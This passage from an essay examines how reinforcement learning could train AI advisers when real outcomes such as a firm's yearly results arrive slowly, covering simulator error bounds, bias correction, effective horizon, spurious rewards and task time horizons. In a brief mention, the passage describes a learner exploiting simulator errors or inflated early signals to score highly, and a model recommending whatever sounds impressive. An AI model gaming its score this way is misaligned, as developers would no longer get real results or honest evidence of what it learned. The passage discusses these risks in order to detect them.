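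Old randomised trials would provide a better test of whether skill at predicting outcomes carries over to choosing actions. A developer could describe two treatments to the forecaster, ask it to predict the difference in results, and compare its answer with the measured effect. Those trials assigned treatments at random, so the forecaster would need to know what the treatments do to succeed. Advice unlike anything in the old trials would still have to be tested in a new one.

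### Simulated firms

A simulator lets an agent try any action without waiting a year for the result. Gazi and colleagues give the example of an agent that trained entirely in simulation and then beat champion players of the racing game Gran Turismo without learning anything more during the races. The game is itself a computer program whose rules stayed much the same, which is not true of an economy.

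The effect of errors in a simulator is easy to bound. Suppose that, in every state and after every action, the simulator assigns at most a fraction η of the probability to the wrong next states. We can then run the simulated firm and a real firm side by side so that they stay together with a probability of at least 1 − η each month. The chance that they have separated by the end of H months is at most

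1 − (1 − η)^H ≤ Hη.

If the real and simulated trajectories never separate, they get the same score. If they do separate, their normalised scores differ by at most 1. The simulator can therefore misstate a policy's value by up to about Hη, even if it scores final results correctly. With η = 0.01 and H = 12, that is 0.12.

The error can be twice as large when a developer compares two policies, because the simulator may overrate one by 0.12 and underrate the other by 0.12. To guarantee a policy within 0.1 of the best, η would have to be below 0.1/24, or about 0.4%. Switching to daily decisions does not necessarily increase the total error, because a firm changes less in a day than in a month, so the error per step should also be smaller. At 0.03% per day, the total over a year is about 0.11.

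This is a worst case in which every error affects the score in the same direction. The horizon-free proofs rely on random errors in estimated probabilities largely cancelling over many steps, but systematic errors may not cancel. For example, if the simulator's designers underestimate how many customers leave after a price rise, the simulated firm gains a little too much every time it raises prices.

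Real outcomes can correct the estimate for a particular policy. The developer runs the policy on some real firms, has the simulator predict each firm's score from its starting condition, and calculates

average simulated score + average of (real score − simulated score).

The first average can use any number of simulated firms. The second average corrects the bias, and it is less noisy than the real scores alone if the simulator predicts well. If the simulator's predictions explain half of the variation between firms, the developer needs half as many real firms for the same precision, and if they explain 10%, the developer needs 90% as many.

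The correction applies only to situations the real firms have experienced. If none of them has tried heavy discounts, their results can agree perfectly with a simulator that is badly wrong about them. A learner that searches the simulator for the highest score may then exploit this error, much as it can find advice that inflates an early signal. The developer therefore has to test the new policy on real firms after each substantial change and wait another year for the results. Monthly records make the simulator faster to repair because they show which transitions it got wrong, whereas a bad final score shows only that something was wrong.

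### Starting with a short list or a good policy

Under a worst-case bound, a learner needs many of its episodes to rule out processes that no informed person would consider likely. Prior training can rule out some of these processes in advance.

The simplest case is choosing from a short list of policies. Testing N policies separately takes about N/ε² firms, while learning the best policy from scratch takes about SA/ε² in a process with S states and A actions that is the same every month. With 10 states and 5 actions, testing the list takes fewer firms if it has fewer than 50 policies.

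The guarantee then only compares the chosen policy with the best one on the list. If a language model has learned to recommend whatever sounds impressive, all its suggestions may share that fault, and the test will select the least harmful of them. Including current practice and a few suggestions from other sources would at least show whether the model's suggestions are all poor.

A good starting policy also reduces the amount of exploration, as in the earlier example of the experienced consultant.

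*Bridging RL Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan, 2023) turns this idea into a measure of difficulty called the *effective horizon*. This is roughly how many steps a learner must plan ahead to identify the best next action, if it judges what comes after those steps by acting at random. Theorists also use the term for an unrelated quantity based on the discount factor.

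To see how this works, consider a learner that tries every sequence of k actions from its current position. After each sequence, it acts at random until the end of the episode, repeats this m times and averages the scores. It then commits to the first action of the best sequence and moves on to the next decision. Over H decisions, this takes about

H × A^k × m

episodes. The effective horizon is the smallest possible value of k + log_A m, so it includes both the depth of the search and the number of repetitions. If even random play does better after a good move than after a bad one, k can be 1 and m can be small, and the exponent stays low in a game with hundreds of moves. On the 12-step combination lock with five actions per step, random play after the right first action succeeds only once in 49 million attempts, so the effective horizon is about as long as the lock.

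Laidlaw and colleagues calculated the effective horizon for 155 deterministic environments from common benchmarks. Popular deep learning algorithms tended to succeed where the best action under random play was also the best action overall, and to fail elsewhere. The effective horizon predicted their performance better than earlier bounds did, and it also predicted the benefit of replacing random play with a previously trained policy. On the lock, after the right first action, a policy that is right 70% of the time succeeds once in 51 attempts, compared with once in 49 million for random play.

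This helps explain why practice can be much easier than the worst case. But the findings apply to deterministic environments, where repeating the same actions always gives the same result, so they do not weaken the 1/ε² requirement for comparing policies on real firms.

### Learning from very few examples

Some language models have improved after training on very little data. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports that training on a single mathematics problem raised a small model's accuracy on a standard test from 36% to 73.6%. Training on about 1,200 problems gave nearly the same result.

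An example here means a problem, which the model attempted many thousands of times, with a computer scoring each attempt immediately. A firm provides only one attempt in a year. The result therefore shows that a model may need few different tasks, but it may still need many outcomes.

It is also unclear how much such models learn from the scores. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained a related mathematics model with random rewards. Its accuracy on the same test rose by about 21 percentage points, compared with 29 for correct rewards. Models from other families gained little or nothing from random rewards. Training seems mostly to have brought out methods that the first model had already learned from text. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* is consistent with this, since it found that training changed only a few of the model's decisions.

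This is encouraging for a developer who wants better performance from few outcomes, but less so for one who wants to use the outcomes as a check. If random scores produce most of the improvement, then improvement after training is poor evidence that the model has learned from the real outcomes. A developer could test this by training a second copy of the model on shuffled outcomes, with each firm's score assigned to a different firm, and comparing the two copies on new firms.

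### From short tasks to longer ones

Prior training can also use tasks with quick results. Suppose a project has 12 stages and a model gets each right half the time. It gets all 12 right in only one project in 4,096. If practice on single stages raises its success rate to 90% per stage, it completes 28% of projects, which is often enough for final results to be informative.

In *Bootstrapping LLMs to Reason over Longer Horizons via Reinforcement Learning*, Motwani and colleagues (2025) joined simple school mathematics problems into chains, in which later problems depended on earlier answers, and scored only the final answer. Training began with short chains and moved to longer ones as the model improved. Accuracy on harder mathematics tests rose to as much as 2.06 times its original level. They also proved that, under their assumptions, gradually lengthening the chains avoids the exponential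 number of attempts that training on full-length chains requires.

Those chains were long because they had many steps, each of a familiar kind. Running a firm for a year also involves effects that don't occur in shorter tasks. For example, heavy discounts may look good in every one-month exercise but empty the firm's bank account by the tenth month. Practice on short tasks can teach an adviser to read accounts or plan a hire, but it can't show how customers respond after ten months unless someone has recorded or simulated that response.

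The same distinction matters for a widely cited measure of AI progress. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimates a model's *time horizon*, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Time horizons have grown rapidly, which is good evidence that models can carry out longer pieces of work, but they don't include the wait for an outcome. A programming project that takes a person a week may take a computer a few minutes to test, while a doctor may choose a drug dose in ten minutes and learn a year later whether it was right. A model with a time horizon of a month could therefore do all of an adviser's monthly work and still have to wait until the end of the year to find out whether its advice helped.
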